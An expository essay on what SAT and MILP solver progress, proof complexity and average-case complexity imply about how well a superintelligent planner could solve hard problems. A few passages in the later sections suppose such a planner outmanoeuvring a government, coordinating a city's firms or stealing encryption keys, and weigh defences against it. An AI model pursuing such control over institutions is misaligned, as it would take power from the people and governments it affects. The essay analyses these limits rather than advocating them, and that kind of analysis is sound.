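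In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT surveyed 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers to avoid picking only successes. Nearly half had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that they became useful for different purposes. Sherry and Thompson compared proven worst-case growth rates in running time and ignored constant factors. That measure would capture little of the progress in SAT and MILP solvers, which happened mostly on instances far from the worst case. The survey is therefore better evidence that progress varies among algorithm families than that the progress of solvers is typical.

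### How researchers choose the instances

Most benchmark collections leave out easy instances because researchers learn very little from timing a solver that finishes in a few milliseconds. But solvers tend to speed up more on hard instances, so a higher threshold for excluding easy ones raises the average speedup. Koch and colleagues discarded instances that the old solvers finished in less than ten seconds and the new ones in less than one. The organizers of a 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean problems, a relative of SAT with numerical constraints, also limited the number of easy instances in their main contests, according to PB Competition's *Benchmarks selection*.

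For the 2026 SAT competition, SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* requires each team to submit 20 new instances. At least ten must be ones that the older solver MiniSat can't solve in a minute but the team's own solver can solve in an hour. This is a sensible way to make the contest interesting, but such instances would overstate progress since MiniSat, because the rule excludes many that MiniSat already solved quickly.

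Koch and colleagues made the opposite selection at the hard end. They excluded instances that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours, since the old ones had little chance of solving them. The average speedup therefore leaves out instances that would have lowered it, because they still couldn't be solved within that limit after twenty years of research.

Developers also tune their solvers to well-known benchmarks. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning on the MIPLIB collections and accept that it may exaggerate the progress. Evidence from SAT suggests that tuning to known instances did not cause most of the gains there. If it had, solvers should have improved least on random formulas, which the organizers generated afresh for each competition. Grace found that they improved more on these than on industrial and handcrafted formulas, which developers could study in advance.

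Luck can also affect individual results, because listing the same constraints in a different order can change a MILP solver's running time enormously. Koch and colleagues shuffled each instance ten times and found that the new solvers, running on one core, were about half as sensitive to the order as the old ones. Speed measurements don't capture this improvement, but it would matter to a firm that needs its routes by seven every morning.

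The hardest bias to correct arises before anyone collects a benchmark, because people formulate their problems to suit what solvers can handle. In 2001 a courier firm with five depots might have planned each one separately because a solver would never have finished a joint model. Today the firm plans all five together and may contribute that model to a public collection, where the solvers of 2001 perform very badly on it. The collection has no model of the whole city's traffic, with every rival's vans and every customer's habits, because nobody has found a way to write one that a solver could use.

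## How solvers exploit structure and where they fail

The largest speedups in solvers have come far more from examining fewer possibilities than from examining each one faster. A solver can skip possibilities only if the problem instance has structure that lets it rule out many of them at once. A superintelligent planner could expect similar success only on problems that have such structure.

### How a SAT solver learns from a dead end

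Nearly every leading SAT solver uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. A clause is a single rule made of alternatives, such as "not Ann, or Dee". Suppose a night shift has five possible workers, Ann, Bo, Chen, Dee and Eli, and these rules:

1. If Ann and Chen both work, so does Dee.
2. If Chen and Dee both work, so does Eli.
3. Ann, Dee and Eli can't all work.
4. Chen or Eli works.
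5. Bo works only if Chen or Dee does.

Rule 1 is the clause "not Ann, or not Chen, or Dee", and the others translate in the same way.

The solver starts by guessing, say, that Ann works. No rule forces anything yet, so it guesses that Bo works and then that Chen does. Rule 1 now forces Dee to work, and rule 2 then forces Eli to. Working out these forced consequences is called unit propagation. But Ann, Dee and Eli are now all working, which rule 3 forbids, so the solver has hit a conflict.

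A simple backtracking program would undo its latest guess and carry on, but a CDCL solver first traces the conflict back to its causes. Eli is working only because Chen and Dee are, so rules 2 and 3 together forbid the combination of Ann, Chen and Dee. Dee is working only because Ann and Chen are, so adding rule 1 shows that Ann and Chen can't both work. The solver adds this to the formula as a sixth rule, which the other rules implied but didn't state.

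Bo doesn't appear in the new rule, so the guess about Bo didn't contribute to the conflict. The solver jumps back past that guess to the one about Ann, and the new rule immediately keeps Chen at home. Rule 4 then forces Eli to work, rule 3 keeps Dee at home, and rule 5 keeps Bo at home. Ann and Eli work the shift, and every rule is satisfied.

A simple backtracking program would have kept Bo on the shift and tried leaving Chen off. When that failed too, it would have sent Bo home, tried Chen again and reached the same contradiction. One repetition does no harm, but with thirty irrelevant guesses between Ann and Chen, the program could reach that contradiction up to 2^30 times, or about a billion.

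Solvers also restart now and then, dropping all their guesses but keeping the rules they have learned. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, tested restarts on 2,145 formulas from a software-testing tool. A solver that restarted after every conflict took 6 seconds on average, while one that never restarted took 18.

In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide a better measure of what learning contributes. They collected 766 families of formulas from chip verification. Solving the formulas in a family determines whether a particular circuit can reach a forbidden state on its K-th clock cycle, for K from 1 to 100. The formulas get longer as K rises, so their solving times, unlike ordinary benchmark results, show how difficulty grows with size.

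| Growth of solving time | Families, with clause learning | Families, with simple backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial but faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Too few results to classify | 17 | 89 |

Learning almost doubled the number of families with linear growth. The title of *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) indicates that learning has a provably exponential advantage over DPLL, the simple backtracking method, on some formulas. But even with learning, about a fifth of the families showed exponential growth. The categories are best fits over at most 100 cycles, and slow exponential growth can look polynomial in that range.

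A faster solver could look much further ahead for most of these circuits but hardly any further for the exponential ones, so both sides of the argument about planners can find support in a single collection of similar problems.

### Branch and bound

MILP solvers use a different method, and the earlier workshop example is small enough to show it in full. A table earns 5 and takes 6 hours and 1 board. A bench earns 4 and takes 4 hours and 2 boards. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards.

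The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy, and finds the plan of 3 tables and 1.5 benches. Half a bench can't be sold, so the solver splits the problem into plans with at least 2 benches and plans with at most 1. Every whole-number plan is in one part or the other. If a part still has a fractional answer, the solver splits it again.

| Subproblem | Best plan if fractions are allowed | Profit |
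|---|---|---|
| No extra limit | 3 tables, 1.5 benches | 21 |
| At least 2 benches | 2 tables, 2 benches | 18 |
| At most 1 bench | 3.33 tables, 1 bench | 20.67 |
| At most 1 bench and at least 4 tables | 4 tables, no benches | 20 |

The solver can discard the remaining part, which has at most 1 bench and at most 3 tables, without solving it. No plan with at most 1 bench earns more than 20.67, and whole-number plans earn whole-number profits, so none of them can beat the plan worth 20. Discarding parts based on their bounds makes the method practical, because in a large problem a discarded part may contain billions of plans.

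A cutting plane can avoid the splitting. Halving the rule about hours gives 3 × tables + 2 × benches ≤ 12. Adding the rule about boards gives 4 × tables + 4 × benches ≤ 18, so the workshop can make at most 4.5 pieces of furniture. Since it makes whole pieces, it can make at most 4. This new rule excludes the plan with 1.5 benches but keeps every whole-number plan that the original rules allow. Under the new rule, the best plan is 4 tables and no benches, even when fractions are allowed. Because that plan uses only whole numbers, the solver finishes after a single subproblem.

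Cuts, like learned clauses, follow from the original rules and remove many dead ends at once. Both help explain why newer solvers examine far fewer subproblems than older ones did.

### Backdoors, treewidth and communities

None of this explains why a few learned rules are often enough. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) proposed that practical instances contain a small set of variables, called a backdoor, on which everything else depends. In the roster, the variable for Eli is a backdoor by itself. If Eli stays at home, rule 4 makes Chen work, rule 2 keeps Dee at home and rule 1 keeps Ann at home. Every rule then holds whether Bo works or not. This is a *weak* backdoor, since one setting leads to a solution. With a *strong* backdoor, every setting leads quickly to a solution or a contradiction.

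A formula with a strong backdoor of 20 variables needs at most about a million quick checks, even if it has a million variables. Backdoors in real formulas seem to be larger. According to Zulkoski and colleagues, earlier researchers found weak backdoors of around 1 per cent of the variables in many industrial formulas that have solutions. In a formula with a million variables, that would be 10,000 variables, with 2^10,000 possible settings. The limit on the number of checks is then too high to be useful, although the solver may still benefit from having fewer variables to search over.

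A small backdoor can also be useless to anyone who doesn't know what values to give its variables. The 128 bits of a cipher's key are a backdoor, because once they are fixed, propagation computes everything else. An attacker knows which variables these are but still has 2^128 possible settings to choose from. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) includes a general result about backdoors that are easy to find but hard to assign values to.

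Treewidth measures how far a formula's graph is from being a tree. The graph has a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The treewidth is 1 if the graph is a tree and n − 1 if all n dots are joined to each other. Some algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the length of the formula, so any formula with low treewidth can be solved quickly.

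Mateescu (2011), in *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, calculated upper and lower bounds on the treewidth of 287 competition formulas. Some that the winning solver couldn't finish in 10,000 seconds had a lower treewidth than others it had solved. Zhang and colleagues note that the chip-checking families have small treewidth and that an algorithm built around treewidth would take linear time on all of them, yet the CDCL solver took exponential time on 148. CDCL solvers don't use the method that makes formulas with small treewidth fast to solve.

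The third proposal is that industrial formulas fall into communities, groups of variables that share many clauses with each other and few with the rest. Modularity, which measures this on a scale from −0.5 to 1, averages 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones in Zulkoski and colleagues' data. A solver might do well by settling one community at a time, but it adds connections as it learns, and *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that this tends to destroy the original communities.

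High modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy to solve, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) prove in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*. Their construction starts with any hard formula and adds one new variable, plus clauses that connect all the variables and are satisfied when the new variable is true. It then makes twenty separate copies of the result. No clauses link the copies, so each is its own community and the modularity is at least 0.95, but the whole formula has a solution only if the original did. A fast method for solving all highly modular formulas would therefore give a fast method for solving all formulas.

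These proposals could still predict solving times in practice. Zulkoski and colleagues tested them on about 7,000 formulas. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the logarithm of solving time that their models accounted for. "Crafted" formulas are mostly mathematical puzzles written to be difficult.

| Information besides the formula's size | Industrial | Crafted | Software testing |
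|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 84 |
| Weak backdoors | 4 | 11 | 54 |
| Treewidth | 5 | 7 | 91 |
| Communities | 6 | 22 | 86 |
| Backdoors that allow for learning and restarts | 14 | 26 | 87 |
| Best combination of five measures | 29 | 57 | 93 |

Some measures take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve, so the rows cover different instances and small differences between them mean little. Differences between the columns are more informative. Size alone was nearly enough to explain the variation among the software-testing formulas, which all came from one program. For industrial formulas from many sources, even the best combination of measures left more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

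Li, Chung and colleagues did much better in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) by looking for communities within communities. Their model accounted for 83 per cent of the variation across five kinds of formula, though only 48 per cent for formulas from cryptography. They had removed formulas that the solver finished instantly or not at all, which are the cases a planner would most want to predict. In artificial formulas they generated to test the effect directly, increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

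Szeider (2022) distinguishes structure that guarantees fast solving, such as backdoors and treewidth, from structure that only correlates with it, such as communities. The guarantees are too weak at the sizes found in industry.

### Solving one stretch at a time

A newer explanation concerns how much the solver has to remember. A courier firm that plans its week one day at a time can plan Tuesday if it knows where the vans ended up on Monday night and which parcels are left. It doesn't need Monday's routes. If a short summary like this is enough every evening, planning a hundred days takes about a hundred times as much work as planning one. If the summary grows each day, the work can grow much faster than the number of days.

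Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, turned this idea into a theorem about formulas that have no solution. A proofdoor is a division of the formula into a sequence of chunks, with a summary after each chunk of what the formula so far implies about the variables it shares with the rest. If there are n variables, k chunks and at most c clauses in each summary, some proof of unsolvability has length at most about n × k × c × 3^(w + s). Here w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the number of earlier facts that each new fact depends on. Only w + s is in the exponent, and the last factor rises from 243 when w + s is 5 to about 3.5 billion when it is 20.

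Zhang and colleagues, one of whom helped prove the theorem, tested the idea on the chip-checking families, where each clock cycle is a natural chunk. As the number of cycles grew, the summaries usually stayed about the same size in the linear families and grew exponentially in most of the exponential ones. One circuit, 6s54, took exponential time when the number of cycles was odd and linear time when it was even, and the size of its summaries followed the same pattern.

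A further check tested whether the solver derived the summaries in order. With one standard way of computing the summaries, it did so in 102 of the 133 linear families where the check finished, and in 7 of the 18 exponential ones. Another 162 checks ran out of time, including most of those on exponential families. The evidence favours the proofdoor explanation over the older ones on these circuits, but nobody has tested it as thoroughly on scheduling or routing.

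The explanation is also incomplete, because the theorem shows only that a short proof exists and that an idealized solver with perfect guesses would find it. A real solver has to guess well without help. Singh and colleagues show how much the division into chunks matters, using formulas for checking whether two circuits compute the same arithmetic. For some of these formulas, one division gives short summaries, while another requires a summary with at least 2^n clauses, where n is the number of binary digits in each input.

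### Formulas that defeat clause learning

The solver combined rules 2 and 3 of the roster using a step called resolution, which infers "Y or Z" from "X or Y" and "not X or Z". Every rule a CDCL solver learns comes from a chain of these steps. When the solver shows that a formula has no solution, its work amounts to a resolution proof, so it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof has. Mull and colleagues point out that this limit holds whichever variables the solver guesses and whenever it restarts. A superintelligence choosing the guesses would face the same limit if it kept to this method.

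Even the shortest resolution proof of a very simple fact can be astronomically long. Four vans can't park in three bays if each bay holds one van. A child can see this case of the pigeonhole principle without trying any arrangement, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the principle grow exponentially with the number of bays. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, cites the principle as an example of theory correctly predicting failure, then notes that solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables.

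The pigeonhole formula is artificial, but randomly generated formulas are also hard for resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that if a formula's clauses are picked at random, and there are enough of them to rule out every solution, its shortest resolution proof is almost always exponentially long. Solvers that handle industrial formulas with millions of variables can fail on random ones with several hundred. Mull and colleagues extended the result to random formulas with built-in communities, provided there aren't too many. Those formulas came from a model that other researchers had designed to imitate industrial ones.

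Even when a short proof exists, finding it may be infeasible. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a resolution proof close to the shortest. The paper shows how to convert any 3-SAT formula F into a second formula G that never has a solution. If F has a solution, that solution can be used to build a short resolution proof that G has none. If F has no solution, every resolution proof that G has no solution is longer than roughly 2^√r, where r is the size of G. An algorithm that quickly found near-shortest proofs could therefore be used to determine whether F has a solution, and so to solve SAT.

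An earlier result of this kind assumed the exponential time hypothesis. Atserias and Müller's theorem about polynomial time assumes only that P ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption.

Singh and colleagues add that no program can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its resolution proofs stay short as the formulas grow. Researchers may find more kinds of easy instance, but they will never have a complete test for them.

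### Changing the method

The limit on the parking problem applies to resolution, and other methods, such as counting, avoid it easily. Each of the four vans needs at least one bay, so the number of van-and-bay pairs is at least 4. Each of the three bays takes at most one van, so the number of pairs is at most 3. An MILP solver can add up these inequalities and reach the contradiction 4 ≤ 3. For 1,001 vans and 1,000 bays, it adds 2,001 inequalities, which takes almost no time.

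Another method is symmetry breaking. Renumbering the bays doesn't change the problem, so the solver can assume the first van is in bay 1. Bays 2 and 3 are still interchangeable, so it can put the second van in bay 2. The third van then has to take bay 3, which leaves no bay for the fourth. With 20 vans and 19 bays, the first 19 vans can fill the bays in about 120 quadrillion ways, but with symmetry breaking the solver has to check only one.

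Parity constraints are also hard for resolution. Suppose exactly one of Ann and Bo works, exactly one of Bo and Chen, and exactly one of Ann and Chen. Adding up the three statements counts each person twice, which gives an even number, but the total must be three, so no roster works. Resolution can handle three people, but some large sets of such rules, known as Tseitin formulas, need exponentially long resolution proofs. A program that treats the rules as equations can solve them by the elimination method taught at school. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026) adapts clause learning to rules of this type.

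These successes support Gwern's argument that a planner can often avoid a hard problem by using a different method. In each case, though, someone had understood why the old method failed. Symmetry breaking achieves little on random formulas, which have no useful symmetry. If P ≠ NP, every method has some instances that it can't solve in polynomial time. Most theorists also believe that in every proof system, some formulas have only very long proofs. An AI that invents better methods will keep reducing the number of problems that are hard only because of the methods now in use, but some problems will remain hard.

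### Whether the structure comes from nature or from people

Li and colleagues expect formulas to be modular because people build modular systems. Engineers divide a chip into parts so that separate teams can design and test them, and companies usually change a design that nobody can check. Courier firms divide cities into districts for similar reasons. On this account, solvers succeed partly because people had already made the problems manageable for themselves.

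In the chip-checking study, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clauses, and the terms within them, in formulas from linear families. Their only other change was to switch the meaning of true and false for about 1 per cent of the variables. The logical problem stayed the same, but the solver took more than eight times as long on average. So part of its speed had come from the order in which another program had written the formula out, one clock cycle after another. A planner that has to assemble its own description of a situation would need to find a good order first.

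Structure also arises without human design. In any city, a blocked street mostly affects nearby deliveries, and a van's position depends on where it was an hour earlier. Evolution may also favour manageable problems. Finding the most stable shape of a protein is NP-hard in simplified models, but a protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, so organisms mostly contain proteins that fold quickly. This is one reason not to treat AlphaFold's success as evidence about arbitrary molecules.

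Nobody has measured how much structure there is in the problems that would matter most to a superintelligent planner, such as running an economy or outmanoeuvring a government. Institutions have departments and budgets that limit how much one decision affects another, and a planner could exploit those divisions. But a plan nobody has tried before may require coordinating decisions across them. For example, a planner might want to coordinate every firm in a city at once, and the firms did not organise themselves to make that problem easy to solve.

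An adversary could remove structure deliberately. Buss mentions a family of formulas that have solutions, but theorists expect that no method could feasibly find them. Solving one means recovering the input of a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. A government that encrypts its messages gives a hostile planner this problem. It could also hide a difficult core in an otherwise easy problem, much as Mull and colleagues hid a hard formula inside tidy communities.

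This defence fails if the planner can steal the key or otherwise get round the problem, as in Gwern's examples. The adversary also has to deal with whatever complexity it creates. A firm that scrambles its depot to confuse a rival makes its own parcels harder to find. Encryption avoids this because the key keeps the problem easy for whoever holds it, but hardly anything else that a government or a firm does has an equivalent of a key.

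## What average-case complexity theory says about typical instances

Solvers can handle most of the instances engineers give them. Fortnow recalls in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that a proof of NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up on a problem, and says it is now a starting point for trying other approaches. But the solvers' success rate is measured only on instances people happened to collect. Average-case complexity theory replaces the collection with a probability distribution, so theorists can prove how often an algorithm succeeds. They have found that almost every random instance of some NP-hard problems is easy. For other NP-hard problems, random instances almost certainly have excellent solutions, but no known fast algorithm finds solutions close to that quality.

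### Making "typical" precise

Leonid Levin founded average-case complexity theory in 1986. According to *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008), he had noticed that many NP-hard problems might be easy on most inputs. He therefore studied distributional problems, which pair a problem with a probability distribution over its instances.

An algorithm's average running time can be polynomial on one machine and exponential on another that is only polynomially slower, so polynomial average running time is a poor definition of "easy on average". Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input except one in 2^n, where it takes 2^n steps. Its average is about n² + 1. On a simpler machine that squares every running time, the rare input takes 2^(2n) steps and adds 2^n to the average, which is now exponential. Levin's definition avoids this problem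 by requiring the average of T^ε to be at most polynomial, where T is the running time and ε is some fixed number above zero. This allows very slow instances if they are rare enough. With ε = 1/2, instances that take 100 times as long have to be roughly ten times as rare.

Whether typical instances are hard can depend entirely on the distribution they are drawn from. In 1992 Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that under a distribution that gives more weight to instances with short descriptions, every algorithm's average running time is about as bad as its worst. The phrase "the slowest input of size n for this program" is a short description of the worst instance, so that instance gets a substantial share of the probability. This result suggests that real problems need not be easy just because they are simple to describe.

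### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are compatible with what theorists can prove. Three of them depend on one-way functions, which must be hard to reverse even on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate.

| World | What is true there | What it would mean for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | It can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. |
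| Heuristica | Some instances of NP problems are hard, but typical ones are easy under every distribution a fast program can sample | A rival needs about as long to find a hard instance as the planner needs to solve it. |
| Pessiland | Typical instances of some problems are hard, but one-way functions don't exist | It meets hard problems, and nobody can use them to keep secrets. |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Rivals can hide messages if they have already shared a key. |
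| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Rivals who have never met can hide messages too. |

Most cryptographers believe we live in Cryptomania, where secure public-key encryption is possible. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warns that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, which AI might break. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects some new algorithms to break ciphers now in use. He was virtually certain in late November that AI companies already had unpublished results of this kind, though much less sure what they were. Breaking one cipher wouldn't take us out of Cryptomania, which needs only one secure public-key system.

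A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would leave the other four worlds possible, including Heuristica, where a planner would hardly ever encounter a hard instance.

### Why NP-hardness doesn't make typical instances hard

The reductions that prove NP-hardness usually produce contrived instances, which may be a vanishing fraction of all instances. To show that typical instances are hard too, a proof would have to turn any given instance into random-looking ones whose answers reveal the original answer.

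For some problems, a program that solves a small fraction of instances can be used to solve all of them. A discrete logarithm is the exponent x in g^x = y, where only remainders after division by a large prime are kept. To find x for a hard y, a program can multiply y by g^r for a random r. The product is equally likely to be any of the possible values, and its logarithm is x + r, so subtracting r gives x. If the program solves only 1 per cent of instances, this takes about a hundred tries on average.

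Nobody has such a trick for an NP-complete problem. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow, and later Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, showed that one broad type of reduction can't provide it unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes Levin's proof that a particular NP problem with a simple distribution is at least as hard on average as any other NP problem whose distribution a fast program can compute. A later theorem shows that if every yes-or-no question in NP were easy on uniformly random inputs, finding the solutions, which is what planners need to do, would be easy too.

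### Problems that become easier when the data are noisy

Of all solvers, the simplex method for linear programs is the one whose success average-case methods explain best. George Dantzig invented it in 1947. It moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed plans and never makes the plan worse. In the workshop example, it could go from making nothing, to 4 tables for a profit of 20, to 3 tables and 1.5 benches for a profit of 21. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that one version of the method visits all 2^d corners of certain programs with d variables, but users hardly ever saw such long runs.

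Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in 2001 with smoothed analysis. The method adds a small random error to every number in a linear program and averages the running time over the possible errors. The smoothed running time is the highest such average for any program of a given size. Spielman and Teng proved a bound on it that is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of an error. Bad instances exist, but small random errors in their data usually make them easy to solve.

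Their bound grew as σ^−30, so making the errors 100 times smaller multiplied it by 10^60. Sophie Huiberts, Yin Tat Lee and Xinzhi Zhang reduced the growth to σ^−1.5 in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2022), which lowers that factor to 1,000. Eleon Bach and Huiberts reduced it to σ^−0.5 in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), which lowers the factor to 10. They also proved that no simplex method can improve on this dependence on σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

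Smoothed analysis still doesn't describe real models very well. Most of the numbers in a scheduling model are exactly zero, because most constraints involve only a few variables, and adding noise to every number would make every constraint involve every variable. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) tries to get closer to practice by analysing the simplex method with the scaling rules and error tolerances that programmers build in, though linear programs, which the simplex method solves, aren't NP-hard.

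René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. A program can discard any selection if another weighs no more and is worth at least as much. In the worst case this discards nothing, so 100 items leave 2^100 selections to compare. If every item's value is random and uniform between 0 and 1, later work by Beier, Vöcking and Heiko Röglin implies that the expected number of selections left is at most about 10,000, whatever the weights. A program that adds the items one at a time and discards selections as it goes can then find the best one quickly.

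Beier and Vöcking also proved in 2004 that noise in the numbers makes a problem with yes-or-no variables easy on average if and only if some algorithm, possibly a randomized one, solves it quickly whenever the numbers are small. Knapsack meets this condition because a program can solve it using a table with an entry for every possible total weight. The TSP does not, assuming randomized algorithms can't solve every NP problem quickly. It is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, because the difficulty lies in how the cities connect rather than in the digits of the distances. Random variation may help the courier load its vans, but this theorem gives no reason to expect random traffic delays to make its routes easier to plan.

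In *Branch-and-Bound Solves Random Binary IPs in Polytime*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2020) analysed branch and bound on general integer programs whose coefficients are all random. With a fixed number of constraints, the method probably needs to examine only polynomially many subproblems. They see this as a clue to why it works so well in practice.

*Integrality Gaps for Random Integer Programs via Discrepancy* (2022) gives a more general bound that depends on the integrality gap G, the difference between the best fractional plan and the best whole-number plan. With n variables and m constraints, the number of subproblems is probably at most n^O(m) × e^(2√(2nG)), provided the solver always examines the most promising subproblem first. It may split subproblems on any variable. If G shrinks like (ln n)²/n, as it does up to a constant in some random programs with few constraints, the second factor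 is about n^2.83. If G stayed at 0.1, that factor would be about 10^12 for 1,000 variables and 10^39 for 10,000.

The number of constraints is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem, because it appears in the exponent of n. With 1,000 variables, an exponent of 2 gives a million, while an exponent of 500 gives a number with 1,501 digits. Industrial models often have thousands of constraints, yet the solver finishes, presumably because they have structure that random programs lack. The theorem explains well why branching can work, but it doesn't explain CPLEX's success on problems like airline scheduling.

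### Random formulas with solutions nobody can find quickly

A random k-SAT formula has n variables and α clauses per variable, each made of k terms chosen at random. Each clause rules out one in 2^k of the possible assignments, so the expected number of solutions is 2^n × (1 − 2^−k)^(αn). This falls below one when α passes about 2^k ln 2, or 710 for k = 10. For large k, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that solutions almost always exist up to a sharp threshold very close to this value, namely 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2 plus a correction that vanishes as k grows.

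The best algorithm with a guarantee of finding one of those solutions is Amin Coja-Oghlan's Fix, which starts with every variable set to true and repairs the clauses this violates. It succeeds up to about (2^k/k) ln k clauses per variable, or 236 for k = 10. Between that density and the one where solutions disappear, almost every formula has a solution, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in polynomial time.

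Bresler and Huang proved in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) that a large class of algorithms fails above about 4.911 times Fix's density. The table compares the leading terms of the three formulas, which are accurate only for large k.

| Terms per clause (k) | Density Fix reaches, as a share of the density where solutions disappear | Density above which Bresler and Huang's class fails, as a share of the same |
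|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | No limit below 100% |
| 50 | 11% | 55% |
| 100 | 7% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% |

By these formulas, the theorem rules anything out only when clauses have at least about 22 terms. Few people write rules that long, so the theorem is mainly useful as an example of how problems can be hard without an opponent.

With three terms per clause, the range in which solutions exist but seem infeasible to find is very narrow. Physicists' calculations put the threshold for 3-SAT near 4.267 clauses per variable. Theorists have proved that it is at least 3.52, and *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) gives an upper bound very close to the physicists' value. In 2016 Raffaele Marino, Giorgio Parisi and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi reported that a method called backtracking survey propagation finds solutions very close to the threshold in roughly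 linear time. No one has proved that the method works, but it succeeds on very large formulas. Above the threshold, the task is to prove that no solution exists, and clause learning needs exponentially long proofs to do this.

Clever design matters on these formulas too. Bresler and Huang list results showing that simple backtracking needs exponential time at densities above some constant multiple of 2^k/k, but Fix can work at higher densities when k is large. So Fix, invented in 2009, provably beats simple backtracking on random instances, which have no human-made structure.

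### The overlap gap

Physicists predicted the difficulty from how the solutions are arranged, and mathematicians later proved much of what they predicted. At low densities, the solutions form one big cluster, and a program can move from one solution to another by small changes. Around Fix's limit, the cluster splits into exponentially many small ones that are far apart. Most variables in most solutions are then frozen, which means that changing one of them requires changing a fixed fraction of all the others. In a roster like this, giving Ann a different shift would force thousands of other changes.

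David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan turned this picture into a method for proving that algorithms fail. Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) covers the method and the many random problems in which the best known algorithms fall short. The overlap of two solutions is the fraction of variables on which they agree. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two good solutions have either a small overlap or a large one. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) defines the property with two numbers, ν₁ < ν₂. Any two solutions above a certain quality must have an overlap of at most ν₁ or at least ν₂. The strong form also covers solutions to different but related instances.

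*Balancing fractional Brownian motion* (2026) explains why such a gap is an obstacle. Suppose two solutions always agree on less than 60 per cent of the variables or on more than 90 per cent. Take a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time with new random ones until none of the originals are left. The last formula is then unrelated to the first, so an algorithm's answers to the two agree on only about half the variables. If replacing one clause never changes more than 1 per cent of the answer, some answer along the way must agree with the first on between 60 and 90 per cent of the variables. No two solutions do, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of the formulas.

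The argument applies only to stable algorithms, whose answers change gradually as the instance changes, but this class is broad. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) lists local algorithms, low-degree polynomials and several others. It adds that researchers have recently found similar obstacles for online algorithms, which must commit to each choice before they see the rest of the data. A courier that assigns parcels to vans as they arrive is in this position, as is almost anyone who acts in the world.

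Analyzing only pairs of solutions gives a weak bound for k-SAT, because the gap between pairs appears only at about half the density where solutions disappear. Bresler and Huang got much closer to the limit of the Fix algorithm by proving that certain patterns of many solutions don't occur. Kızıldağ (2025) has since found the exact density at which one version of this gap among many solutions appears, for clauses whose length grows slowly with the number of variables.

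The class they ruled out is low-degree polynomial algorithms, which compute each part of the answer by adding up products of a few input values at a time and then rounding the result. The class includes Fix and many message-passing methods, if these run for a limited number of rounds. Theorists treat its failure as evidence about all fast algorithms because low-degree polynomials do as well as the best known polynomial-time methods on many statistical problems. No theorem establishes this pattern in general, and it has exceptions.

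### A hidden group in a random network

The planted clique problem is the standard example of information that is present in the data but apparently out of reach. Suppose a network has a million accounts, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Somebody then secretly picks a group of accounts and links all its members to one another. The task is to find the group. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (2026) defines a version where the task is only to tell whether the network contains such a group.

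Each account has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a group of 100 adds about 50 links, too few to distinguish from random variation. Belonging to a group of 10,000 adds about 5,000, or ten standard deviations, so counting links is enough to identify the members.

| Size of the hidden group | What algorithms can do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 33 | Chance alone produces groups this large, so even unlimited computation is no help. |
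| From there to well below 1,000 | Exhaustive search would find the group, but no known polynomial-time algorithm does. |
| Around 1,000, the square root of the number of accounts | Polynomial-time methods that use the whole pattern of links succeed. |
| Several thousand or more | Counting each account's links is enough. |

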